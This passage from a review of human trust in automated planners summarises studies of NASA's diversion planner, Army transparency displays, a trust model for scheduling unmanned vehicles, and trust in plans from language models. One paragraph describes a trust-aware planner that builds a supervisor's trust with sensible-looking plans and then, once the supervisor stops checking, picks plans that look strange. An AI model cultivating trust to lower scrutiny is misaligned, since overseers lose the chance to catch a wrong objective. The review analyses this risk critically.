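Checking a plan is harder when it serves several goals, because the operator may not be able to say which of two versions is better. Liu and colleagues expect editing to be less useful in such cases. They also describe an earlier study in which eight oncology professionals used an interactive planner to place radioactive seeds for treating prostate cancer. The professionals showed some sign of coming to trust a type of treatment that was new to most of them, but little sign of coming to trust the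 planner.

People can also be wrong about whether their own changes help. In a simulated production-scheduling task in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, what-if queries improved performance for about half of the participants and worsened it for the rest. All but one participant believed the queries had helped, and mistaken beliefs persisted even after people saw contradictory results.

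## Do explanations and displayed reasoning lead to better use of plans?

A planner can display the reasons for a plan, which researchers call transparency, so that the operator doesn't have to work them out by watching the search or editing the result. Experiments often find that some kinds of transparency raise trust. Few can show that people then use plans better, because in most of them the planner was never wrong or made no recommendation that people could reject.

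### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a transparency model from the US Army's research laboratory, described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It builds on an earlier theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, then understand what it means, then predict what will happen next. The model lists what a display should show to support each step. Suppose an aircraft can't land at its destination, and a planner recommends diverting to Pueblo, Colorado.

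| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner's goal and current plan | Divert to Pueblo, 90 miles away |
| 2 | The reasoning and constraints behind the plan | Storms block the two nearest airports, and Pueblo's runway is long enough |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | 55% chance of landing on the first attempt, but the crosswind forecast is uncertain |

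Level 2 can help an operator notice a wrong objective. For example, an operator with a sick passenger on board would see that the reasons don't mention hospitals. Level 3 helps more with deciding whether to look for another plan. Chen, Procci and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels, and suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short.

They also say that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". A good display should make people trust an unreliable planner less.

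### Agreeing more and relying better

Suppose a planner makes eight recommendations, five right and three wrong. The table compares a display that shows only the plan with two possible explanations.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Agreement with planner | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Persuasive explanation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
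| Informative explanation | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement to 100% and the informative one leaves it unchanged, but only the informative one improves the operator's decisions. To tell the two apart, researchers need to include some wrong recommendations in the experiment and report how often people rejected them.

Rejecting wrong plans more often may not be enough to ensure that operators use good ones. Chen, Procci and colleagues point out that an operator can replace one wrong plan with another.

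*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, notes that people seem to accept automation more readily when it processes information the way they do. An explanation that follows familiar reasoning could therefore raise agreement with a plan even if the plan is bad.

### NASA's diversion planner

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested explanations with 12 airline pilots in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Eleven of the pilots had flown for at least 10,000 hours. The pilots played the role of a ground operator who finds somewhere to land for aircraft that need to divert. NASA's planner compared the runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft. It estimated each runway's risk from factors such as weather, runway length, crosswind and the number of people living under the approach path, then recommended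 the runway with the lowest risk.

Each pilot completed six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft in each. They did two scenarios with each of these displays:

- the recommended runway, with its length, distance and type of approach
- the same details plus the chance of landing on the first attempt
- all of the above plus reasons, covering the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing

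In the Army model's terms, the second display added level 3 and the third added level 2. With every display, pilots could look up the information the planner had used. For half of the aircraft, the recommended runway gave an 80% to 100% chance of landing on the first attempt (low risk), while the best available chance for the rest was 40% to 65% (high risk).

Trust was lowest with the recommendation alone and highest with the full reasons (F = 4.39, which gives p ≈ 0.025). Pilots checked the relevant weather reports or approach charts for 62% to 65% of aircraft when they saw only the recommendation, but for 28% to 44% with the other two displays (p = 0.015).

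| Measure | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored other options, low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored other options, high risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who took every recommendation, low risk | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pilots who took every recommendation, high risk | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

According to the abstract, agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Pilots already agreed with most recommendations, so agreement had little room to rise. For high-risk aircraft, the full reasons may even have made pilots more selective, since only two of the 12 took every recommendation, but with so few pilots that could easily be chance.

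The study can't show whether explanations led to better reliance, because the recommended runway was always the best one by the planner's own calculation. Pilots had no wrong recommendations to reject, which is the only reason they could check less and save effort without missing errors. If the planner had sometimes been wrong about low-risk aircraft, and pilots could discover this only by checking the weather or charts, they would have missed about 38% of the errors without explanations and roughly 70% with them. The displayed reasons might have exposed some errors by themselves, but this experiment couldn't test that.

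Some of the rejections may also have been sensible. When Sadler and colleagues asked pilots what mattered in real emergencies, one of the main answers was whether the airport had services and facilities for their airline. The researchers do not list this among the planner's main factors. A pilot who chose a slightly riskier runway for that reason would have disagreed with the planner's goals rather than with how well it searched for a plan to meet them. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand had asked to set the weights on such factors themselves.

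Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimates but kept looking for alternatives when the risk was high. They suggest that pilots trusted the planner to estimate risk but not to find the best runway. A simpler explanation is that a riskier recommendation leaves more room for improvement. If the recommended runway offers a 95% chance of landing, no other can be more than 5 percentage points better, but if it offers 50%, another could in principle be 50 points better. A pilot who trusted the planner's search equally in both cases would still have more reason to look for alternatives in the second.

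The reasons also left at least one pilot unclear about how the planner worked. In an interview afterward, the pilot suggested a decision model that was effectively the one the planner already used.

### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) did include wrong recommendations. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the planner offered a recommended plan A and a backup plan B. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays, and in three of the eight the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted. Operators had to notice that the planner's model differed from the actual goal, so the study is a good test of whether they can protect their intent.

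*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The next added the planner's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, by making some wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

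When plan A was right, people accepted it about 76% of the time with the simplest display, 87% with reasoning, and 89% with reasoning and uncertainty. These rates would also have risen if people had just become less critical.

The evidence on correct rejection is less direct. According to the abstract, operators' performance rose with transparency, and Bhaskara explains that the study measured performance by how accurately people accepted and rejected recommendations. But that overall score could rise even if people rejected fewer of the wrong plans. With five right plans and three wrong, the 11-point gain in correct acceptance from adding reasoning would outweigh a fall of up to 18 points in correct rejection.

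Adding uncertainty to the display raised acceptance of correct plans by only 2 points, which would raise accuracy across all eight missions by about 1 point. Any larger gain in accuracy must have come from rejecting more wrong plans.

Bhaskara reported that displaying reasoning raised correct acceptance but not trust, while displaying uncertainty raised trust but barely changed correct acceptance. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the effect of the reasoning. Response time and workload didn't increase with transparency, so any benefit didn't come from people taking longer or working harder.

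The task was easier than many planning decisions in that someone who rejected plan A had only plan B to consider. The planner was right in just 62.5% of missions, which may have made people unusually watchful.

In a more recent experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants again chose between two plans for unmanned vehicles, and the planner's recommendations were right 75% of the time. Showing how the planner had reached its recommendation helped people use it more accurately, but showing how confident it was did not. This design can also test whether people rely on the planner more appropriately, because accepting every recommendation would score only 75%.

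*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which uses a similar task, cites earlier studies by the same authors in which more transparency improved the accuracy of use by about 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

### The Army's ground robots and convoys

Two Army experiments on ground robots found that showing a robot's reasoning can raise trust. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot that travelled with soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status. A second also saw its reasoning, shown as the terrain features that helped or hindered it. A third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty.

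The researchers had predicted that more transparency would increase trust. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasoning. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Participants answered questions about the robot but didn't accept or reject its plans, so the experiment can't show that transparency improved reliance.

Bhaskara reports that a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, with a similar robot, also found that displaying the robot's reasoning raised trust and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Situation awareness improved when the display included reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it included uncertainty as well. These participants were also only monitoring the robot.

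Mercado and colleagues found the opposite pattern for trust. This may be because their participants had to catch wrong recommendations, so a warning about uncertainty was useful. For someone who only watches a robot, the same warning may just be one more thing to read. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

In an Army convoy experiment, also in Bhaskara's review, people did have to decide whether to follow a planner's advice to change route. The simplest message said only that the planner recommended a change. A second version gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third added the time of the report. Adding the reason improved decisions only marginally, and adding the time didn't improve them further. The researchers thought the time might have made the message more ambiguous, since people had to decide how much weight to give an hour-old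 report of fog.

That experiment reported a score that combined correct acceptances with correct rejections, so it can't show which of them improved. Separate scores could have shown whether people rejected wrong advice more often.

More information can also slow people down without helping them. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, asked people to choose routes that would leave a team of soldiers with enough energy at the end. Those who saw the least information decided fastest. Many of those who saw the most preferred information sources that were unsuitable for completing the mission. When the team also had a robot to manage, people who failed with the fullest display had taken longer to decide than those who succeeded. The display showed how much energy each route would use but did not recommend one, so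 the study provides little evidence about reliance.

Seeing a planner fail may also outweigh any explanation. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study that tested whether people who watched a robot make a mistake would consider it less reliable even when they could see its reasoning. The title suggests that they did, but perceived reliability is a judgement about the robot and doesn't measure which plans people accept.

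### Showing the planner's cost map

A planner can also show how it scores the whole map. The lunar route-planning tool that Marquez and Cummings tested had a cost map, which coloured each point by the lowest possible cost of getting from there to the goal. Two points of the same colour had the same lowest cost, even if one was much closer to the goal.

Unlike a chart of falling costs, such a map shows a lower bound on the cost of any route, represented by the colour at the starting point. An operator could compare a proposed route's cost with that bound, although colours are too imprecise to reveal small differences. The participants' routes also had to pass through a required area, so even the best route's cost might have been higher than the bound.

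The cost map didn't help much. Marquez and Cummings gave 27 people ordinary contour lines, the cost map or both. The groups did not differ significantly in route quality, total time or situation awareness. Some participants said they hadn't known exactly how to use the cost map.

*Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, by Cummings, Marquez and Roy, reports a second experiment, which included trials in which the planner's cost model was inaccurate. The 34 participants drew routes themselves, and the cost map again made no overall difference. When the goal was to minimise travel time, people with the cost map did better with the inaccurate model than with the accurate one, while people with only contour lines did not improve significantly. But the trial with the inaccurate model came later and used a rotated version of the same map, so practice may explain part of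 the improvement.

The researchers also told participants beforehand that the cost model was inaccurate, so the experiment can't show whether a cost map helps people notice a bad model on their own, as they would need to at work.

A vivid display can even mislead people. When the objective was travel time, small edits to a route caused large jumps in a cost graph below the map. Cummings and colleagues think these jumps made the routes harder to improve. In the inaccurate trial, six of the 34 people submitted routes that were, on average, 17% worse than their first attempts.

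Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, tested whether a display could help people recognise a planner's objective. The planner used separate cost maps for obstacles, signal jammers and possible explosives. Ten Army civilian employees tried to tell from its routes whether it had considered obstacles alone, one of the two threats, or everything. A chart of each route's scores improved their accuracy by about 16% on average, and nine of the ten did better with it.

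This is encouraging because an operator often can't infer the objective from the route alone. However, the participants all judged 44 routes without the chart and then the same 44 with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also never had to accept or reject a route. An operator who recognises that a planner ignored explosives would probably reject its route, but the study didn't test this.

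### Adapting the amount of detail

A display could vary its level of detail if too little hides problems and too much slows people down. *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) reports two experiments on this idea, both involving planning searches for people lost in the wilderness.

In the first experiment, people rated the display as more transparent as it became more detailed, but their ratings fell at the highest level of detail. Trust rose and then levelled off. People made their most accurate decisions with the most detailed display, but also their slowest. A designer who relied on people's ratings could therefore have rejected the display that led to the most accurate decisions. Accuracy is a better measure than trust of what an operator needs, but only separate results for good and bad recommendations would show whether people got better at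 accepting the good ones or rejecting the bad ones.

The second experiment included a display that adjusted its detail to each participant's current level of trust. With this display, trust grew about as quickly as it did with the most detailed display and reached a similar level. Because the adaptive display didn't always show every detail, it could spare operators some reading.

But adapting the display to the operator's trust is risky. If an operator rightly distrusts a bad planner, a display designed to increase their trust could make their decisions worse. It might be safer to add detail when the plan is uncertain or a mistake would have serious consequences, regardless of how much the operator trusts the planner.

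*Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines another option, letting operators choose how much detail they see. In its first experiment, 73 students chose between vehicles for 150 missions. This choice of detail suits operators who know when they need help. But an operator who already trusts the planner too much may ask for less detail and miss the reason to reject a bad plan.

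## When does trust lead people to rely on the planner's output?

An operator who trusts a planner should accept more of its plans and check fewer of them. Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), expresses this expectation as equations and tests some of their predictions on people. In its simulation, which the checkbox and radio-button experiment also used, one person supervises four vehicles searching for targets.

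### A loop from performance to trust and back

In Clare's model, the operator compares how quickly the vehicles cover new ground with how quickly they expected them to. If coverage is slower than expected, trust falls and the operator intervenes more, mainly by creating search tasks, which mark spots on the map for a vehicle to search. Search tasks can speed up coverage because the planner plans only a short way ahead and may leave remote areas unsearched. Faster coverage restores some trust, and the operator intervenes less.

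Workload limits how much an operator's interventions help. They keep nearly all their value until the operator is busy 70% of the time, but that value falls to 40% when the operator is busy 85% of the time and to zero at 100%. An overloaded operator may respond to poor performance by intervening more, which adds to the workload and makes each intervention even less effective.

The trust part of the model has three equations. These use the thesis's values for an average operator, with percentages as decimals:

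- gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) ÷ expected rate
- perceived capability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(12 × (gap − 0.13)))
- change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ 410

Each rate is the number of new map cells covered per second. If the vehicles perform exactly as expected, the gap is 0 and the operator considers the planner 83% capable. A gap of 13% lowers this perceived capability to 50%, and a gap of 30% lowers it to about 12%. Trust moves slowly towards perceived capability, closing about a quarter of the distance every two minutes.

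Two more equations connect trust to what the operator does and what it achieves:

- search tasks per two minutes = 1.9 + 6.1 ÷ (1 + e^(8 × (trust − 0.25)))
- cells per second added by the operator = 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−2.4 × (search tasks − 2.85))) − 1

Suppose an operator starts with 88% trust, expects 5 cells per second and sees 4. The gap is 20%, so perceived capability is 30%. This example holds the gap at 20% to show how the equations work, but in the full model it would keep changing.

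| Minutes into the mission | Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Cells per second added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 48% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 40% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 36% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 33% | 4.0 | 1.8 |

This operator starts to help only when trust drops below about 51%, nearly seven minutes into a 20-minute mission. By then, the period when the vehicles can most easily find new ground has passed. This delay leads Clare to hypothesize that operators would do better if they started with the right level of trust or reached it sooner.

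The negative numbers in the last column show that the model can't represent an operator who relies on the planner completely. Clare ran a mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule and created no search tasks, and used the result, 56.2% of the area covered, to set the planner's unaided speed. That operator's contribution is zero by definition, but the equation gives almost −1 for someone who creates no search tasks. The contradiction never appears in a simulation because the trust equation always produces at least 1.9 tasks.

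### Losing trust in a planner that hasn't changed

The model's operator can also lose trust as the job nears completion, even when the planner is working as well as ever. As the vehicles search more of the map, they find less new ground, so the rate of coverage falls. Without help, they start by covering 2.9 cells per second on a map of 4,150 cells, and this rate falls by about 0.07% per second. The operator's expectations follow with a delay of 190 seconds, and so settle about 190 × 0.07% = 13% too high. Perceived capability is then about 49%, and trust drifts towards that figure.

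Trust also fell during the missions in Clare's later experiment. In their comments, participants mostly blamed unexpected routes or tasks that the planner had left unassigned, so the slowing search may not have been the main cause. But an operator who judges a planner by its rate of progress will tend to distrust it late in any job where the easy gains come first.

### The evidence used to build the model

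Clare built the model from the 60 missions in the checkbox and radio-button experiment. That experiment had no trust ratings, so Clare used participants' satisfaction with the planner's plans instead. Less satisfied participants created more search tasks (a correlation of −0.39), and participants who created more search tasks covered more ground (0.45).

A correlation of −0.39 makes satisfaction a useful but limited indicator of how many search tasks an operator created. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two operators would have created fewer search tasks about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is also unclear whether satisfaction affected intervention or the reverse, because participants gave the ratings after each mission. Low satisfaction may have led them to intervene, or having to intervene often may have made them dissatisfied.

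Clare also compared the 11 missions with the best coverage to the 26 with the worst. In the best missions, operators created more search tasks, which told the vehicles where to look. They also asked for new schedules more often and spent less time on each schedule. The two sets did not differ significantly in how often operators changed the planner's objective or made what-if queries.

The model explained at least 97% of the variation in area covered over time in each group it was fitted to. That is a fairly easy test, since coverage rises quickly and then levels off in every mission. The model explained at most 40% of the variation over time in search tasks and 4% in requests for new schedules. So it is much better at describing how a mission turns out than at predicting when an operator will step in.

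The fitting software also set the starting levels of trust, which were 26% for the best missions and 91% for the worst. Nobody had reported those figures. Clare ran a stronger test by changing people's trust and then observing what they did.

### Changing trust before the mission starts

Forty-eight people, mostly students and researchers at MIT, each completed two 20-minute missions. After the training slides, a third read six genuine comments from earlier users praising the planner as fast, intuitive or smart. Another third read six genuine complaints, for instance that the planner made poor decisions, and the rest read no comments. During the missions, a small window prompted participants every two minutes to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

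Clare later divided participants into gamers, who played computer or video games at least weekly, and non-gamers. The last column shows the coverage the model had predicted for each group as a whole.

| Comments read | Gamers | Non-gamers | Predicted area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5 | 11 | 68.6% |
| None | 7 | 9 | 62.7% |
| Positive | 6 | 10 | 60.3% |

Positive comments changed trust more than complaints did. During the missions, people who had read positive comments rated their trust 15% higher than people who had read nothing, and 24% higher than people who had read complaints. Complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing. By the end, scores on the twelve-item Jian scale no longer differed significantly between the groups.

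The differences in trust had almost no effect on coverage in the whole sample (p = 0.98), but they may have affected how often operators destroyed targets by mistake, which is more serious. This happened in 14 of the 96 missions, where the target was either friendly or a hostile one that the orders still protected. People who had read the complaints flew 11 of those 14 missions. Even if those 11 missions came from only six people and the other three from three different people, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.04.

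People who had read complaints also answered two of the messages that arrived during the mission 61% and 46% more slowly than people who had read praise. Clare suggests that they had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the orders. If so, lowering trust in the planner made people worse at a part of the job that the planner didn't do.

### The 10% improvement among gamers

Gamers who had read complaints covered an average of 66.0% of the area, compared with 59.6% for those who had read praise. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report this as a 10% improvement in performance. They conclude that frequent gamers are more prone to over-trust automation and that priming could help correct this tendency.

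These gamers' behaviour fits the model. Those who had read complaints trusted the planner less, created more search tasks and asked for new schedules more often, but were not significantly busier. Gamers in general trusted the planner more than non-gamers at first, but their trust then fell to about the same level.

But the difference in coverage comes from only 11 people and is only marginally significant (p = 0.086). As in the checkbox experiment, the test also treats each person's two missions as independent, so p could be as high as about 0.2. Among gamers who were shown a low standard for comparison, the difference had a p-value of 0.046, but each group had only four people.

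Clare decided to examine gamers separately after seeing that they used the interface faster and that random assignment had spread them unevenly across another part of the experiment. Someone who examines enough subgroups will usually find one that matches the prediction. The comparison is also between discouraged and encouraged gamers, and neither group differed significantly in coverage from gamers who had read nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lowering gamers' trust leads to better coverage than leaving it alone.

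Non-gamers reported different levels of trust depending on what they had read, but neither their behaviour nor their performance differed significantly. Clare also compared 15 non-gamers whose initial trust was high to four whose initial trust was low. The two groups created search tasks and asked for new schedules at similar rates, although the low-trust group was busier overall.

The best evidence that gamers and non-gamers responded differently is the number of mouse clicks. Complaints raised the number of clicks among gamers but made no difference among non-gamers, and a direct test of that contrast was significant (p = 0.019). The direct test is needed because a significant result for gamers and a non-significant one for non-gamers don't by themselves prove that the groups differed. Clare added the click measure afterwards, so the result needs repeating.

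One possible explanation is that gamers were better able than non-gamers to act on the same doubts. Clare suggests that they had learned from games how to steer automation towards a result. They also finished the same work faster, which left them more time to intervene.

### Raising expectations backfired

The same experiment tested the model's prediction that disappointed operators intervene more. A chart on everyone's screen compared the area covered so far with a reference line, which participants believed was the average for earlier users. The line ended at 53.2% for half of them, the average for the worst earlier missions, and at 76.6% for the other half, the average for the best. The model predicted that the higher line would raise expectations, widen the gap and improve coverage by 8%.

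People who saw the higher line on the chart reported lower expectations than people who saw the lower one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, interventions or coverage. The higher-line group's confidence in their own performance was 30% lower, and 79% of them wrote about feeling pressure or frustration. One stopped looking at the chart after always being below the line.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that operators weigh trust in the planner against confidence in themselves. If only this comparison mattered, people who lost confidence in themselves while their trust held steady should have left more to the planner. Some may have wanted to, while others intervened more to catch up with the line, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. Clare's data can't separate the two reactions, but they do show that self-confidence can change a good deal without any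 visible change in reliance.

### Operators who ignore the planner's prompts

An operator who ignores a planner's prompts to consider a new schedule may seem to distrust it. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), these prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent replanning raised workload and lowered performance. Operators also performed worse when they didn't follow the prompts, and poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general.

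At least a third of the operators ignored the set intervals, but many of them still used the planner. They could ask for a new schedule at any time, and some did so too often, which increased their workload and left the vehicles less able to work at full capacity. A study that counted only responses to prompts would have wrongly recorded these operators as relying on the planner too little.

A request for a new schedule is also an ambiguous sign of trust. Clare's model treats it as a sign of low trust because operators usually request a schedule after adding a search task, but an operator who trusts the planner could make the same request to get its latest plan.

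The 2010 study also found that people with video-game experience followed the prompts more and performed better. The later finding that gamers trust too much concerns a different kind of reliance, so the two findings need not conflict. Reviewing a schedule when prompted saves the operator effort and still leaves room to change the schedule. An operator could sensibly do that without also letting the planner choose where to search, which means accepting its short-sightedness.

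### Letting operators set the prompts

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people could use a dial to set how often the planner prompted them, from every second to every six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

People used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but usually stayed near the starting value.

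| Starting interval | Median interval in use | Operators who never changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 93 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The starting value had no significant effect on how often people asked for new schedules (p = 0.47). Many seem to have kept their own pace regardless of what the planner suggested. Only two people ever finished a mission with the prompts turned off, so outright rejection was rare.

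Even so, people found fewer targets and tracked them for less time when the dial started at 30 seconds. Since they replanned about as often in every condition, the frequent prompts may have interrupted other work. The three missions also weren't identical, and differences in difficulty could have contributed.

Workload did not differ significantly between the starting values, unlike in the earlier study with fixed prompts. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people regulate their own workload, which would be a good reason to offer one even though it did not improve performance overall. They didn't measure trust, and their results suggest that responses to prompts are a poor substitute for measuring it, because a designer can change those responses by choosing a different default.

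### Where less reliance pays off

How much an operator should rely on a planner depends on the task. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues found that human guidance improved the performance of the planner they studied by up to 50%, but made no significant difference on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

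This division is unsurprising given the planner's design. When a vehicle has spare time, the planner looks for the path most likely to reveal new targets, but it considers only the next four waypoints because the calculation grows exponentially with path length. A person can see a large unsearched area on the far side of the map and send a vehicle there. But the planner can divide ten tasks among four vehicles in under a second and work out when each needs to refuel, which people are unlikely to do better by hand.

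"Up to 50%" describes the best case. In Clare's priming experiment, the average mission covered 63.0% of the area, 12% more than the obedient operator's 56.2%. The best participant covered 85.0%, which is 51% more. In 16 of the 96 missions, people covered less than the obedient operator. The obedient operator's figure comes from a single mission, so the exact percentages could change with another run.

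These results explain why lower trust is better in Clare's model, which describes a planner with a known weakness that operators can often correct. If the planner's designers replaced its search method with one that planned the whole map well, the same interventions might only hinder it.

### The cost of checking

Even an operator with serious doubts may have good reason not to check a plan. If trust is treated as the probability that the plan is good, checking is worthwhile when

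(1 − trust) × chance of spotting a fault × cost of the fault > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes one minute and a bad plan would waste 20. An operator who spots every fault should check unless their trust is above 95%, but for one who spots only a quarter of faults, the threshold is 80%. If both have 90% trust, only the first should check. An interface that makes faults easier to see can therefore lead people to check more, even if their trust stays the same.

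Changing what supervisors give up by checking can have a similar effect, as in the earlier example, where they could label images for pay instead of watching a robot. Zahedi and Sreedharan's trust-aware planner takes the supervisor's likely behaviour into account. It first builds trust with plans that look sensible to the supervisor. Once the supervisor is unlikely to step in, it can choose plans that look strange but better meet its objective. This is efficient if the objective is right, but if it is wrong, the supervisor is no longer paying attention when the robot begins to act in ways they might have questioned.

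Heavy workload also makes the planner's output harder to check. One of Clare's participants wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust". Clare doubts that such reliance always means that trust has risen, and the model doesn't include this kind of reliance. In the model, workload only makes interventions less effective, while this participant apparently stopped trying to intervene.

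### When a trust rating predicts acceptance

A trust rating should predict whether someone accepts a plan when the rating and the decision concern the same thing and the person is free to act on what they think.

| The rating is more likely to predict acceptance when | It is less likely to when |
|---|---|
| It concerns the part of the plan that the operator must accept or reject | It covers the whole planner, and the operator trusts some parts more than others |
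| The operator gives it shortly before deciding | The operator gives it hours earlier, or after learning the outcome |
| The operator has time to look for another plan | Other duties take up most of the operator's time |
| The operator knows how to improve a plan | The operator has doubts but no idea what to change |
| Checking costs everyone about the same, and so does a bad plan | Pay, deadlines or consequences differ between operators |

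These conditions are partly inferred, because no experiment in this section compared a trust rating with the operator's decision on the next plan. Clare came closest, collecting a rating every two minutes while people accepted and declined schedules, but the analysis counted search tasks and requests for new schedules rather than those decisions.

Researchers with similar data could test whether operators are more likely to decline the next schedule after giving a low trust rating, and whether this link weakens when they are busy. Comparing each operator's ratings with their own earlier ones would remove lasting differences between people, such as one person's 5 meaning the same as another's 6. If the link held only in quiet periods, reducing operators' workload would be a better way to get them to reject more bad plans than trying to change their trust.

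## How much do people trust plans made by language models?

The operators described so far had to express what they wanted through weights, constraints, sketches or edits. With a language-model planner, they can describe it in words. A dispatcher can ask for a route that reaches the hospital first, even if no designer thought to include urgency. But the planner usually has no explicit objective function, so an operator who prefers their own route can't score both routes to find out whether the search or the objective was at fault.

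The same model can often carry out the plan too, for example by booking the flights it proposed. The operator then has to judge both the plan and the actions, since a good plan doesn't guarantee good actions.

### Plans with one wrong word

A language model's plan can read well even if it doesn't work. Chen and colleagues used a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. In one example plan, the robot picks up ball 3 with its left gripper, moves to room 2 and picks up ball 4 with its right gripper. Changing "right" to "left" would make the plan impossible, because the left gripper is already full, but the sentence would read just as smoothly. A classical planner doesn't make this mistake, because it checks the rules for every action it considers.

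The classical planner in the experiment, Fast Downward, always gave the shortest correct plan. The other three planners were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct. Thirty people saw two plans from each planner. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 when they first saw a plan, and again after getting feedback, an explanation or a revised plan.

| Planner | What people had seen when they accepted or rejected the plan | Trust at first | Trust afterwards | Correct decisions out of 2 |
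|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | The plan | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | The plan | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | The plan and an explanation | – | – | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with revisions | The plan and a revised version | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

People trusted the classical planner much more than plain GPT-4o, perhaps partly because of the feedback on each planner's first plan. But they could spot many of the bad plans. They correctly accepted or rejected 76% of plain GPT-4o's plans, while accepting all of them would have been correct 50% of the time.

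Explanations did not significantly raise trust, which is sensible because half of them told people that the plan was wrong. Correct decisions rose from 1.52 to 1.76, but this doesn't show that explanations help people find faults for themselves, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and people read them before deciding. Even after reading the answer, people got 12% of the decisions wrong. Explanations written by the model might help less, because a model that wrote a faulty plan could also write a convincing account of why it works.

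To get a revision, people picked one of two highlighted steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Trust was slightly higher than with plain GPT-4o, but not significantly so. Chen and colleagues suggest that being able to revise a plan may lead to over-trust, but feedback may be a simpler explanation. People using plain GPT-4o were told after each plan whether it was correct, so they learned that half were wrong. People weren't told whether the revised plans were correct.

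Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. For the difference in correct decisions between the classical planner and plain GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues report Z = −4.31 and p = 0.071, but that Z would give a p-value below 0.0001. The likely cause is the treatment of ties. Their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, normally leaves out people who scored the same with both planners, but the reported Z matches a calculation that counts 29 people as if none had tied. That calculation is (18 − 217.5) ÷ 46.25 = −4.31, where 18 is the test's rank sum. If this explanation is correct, the p-values are probably right, but the effect sizes of about 0.8 they derived from Z are far too large.

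### Trusting good and bad plans alike

Flaws were much harder to spot in He and colleagues' experiment, which had 248 participants and used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The assistant's first plan was correct for three everyday tasks and flawed for three others. The table shows the percentage of the 127 participants who could not edit the plans who trusted each one. These percentages were derived from the published calibration scores, because anyone who was miscalibrated about a flawed plan must have trusted it.

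| Task | First plan | People who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones.

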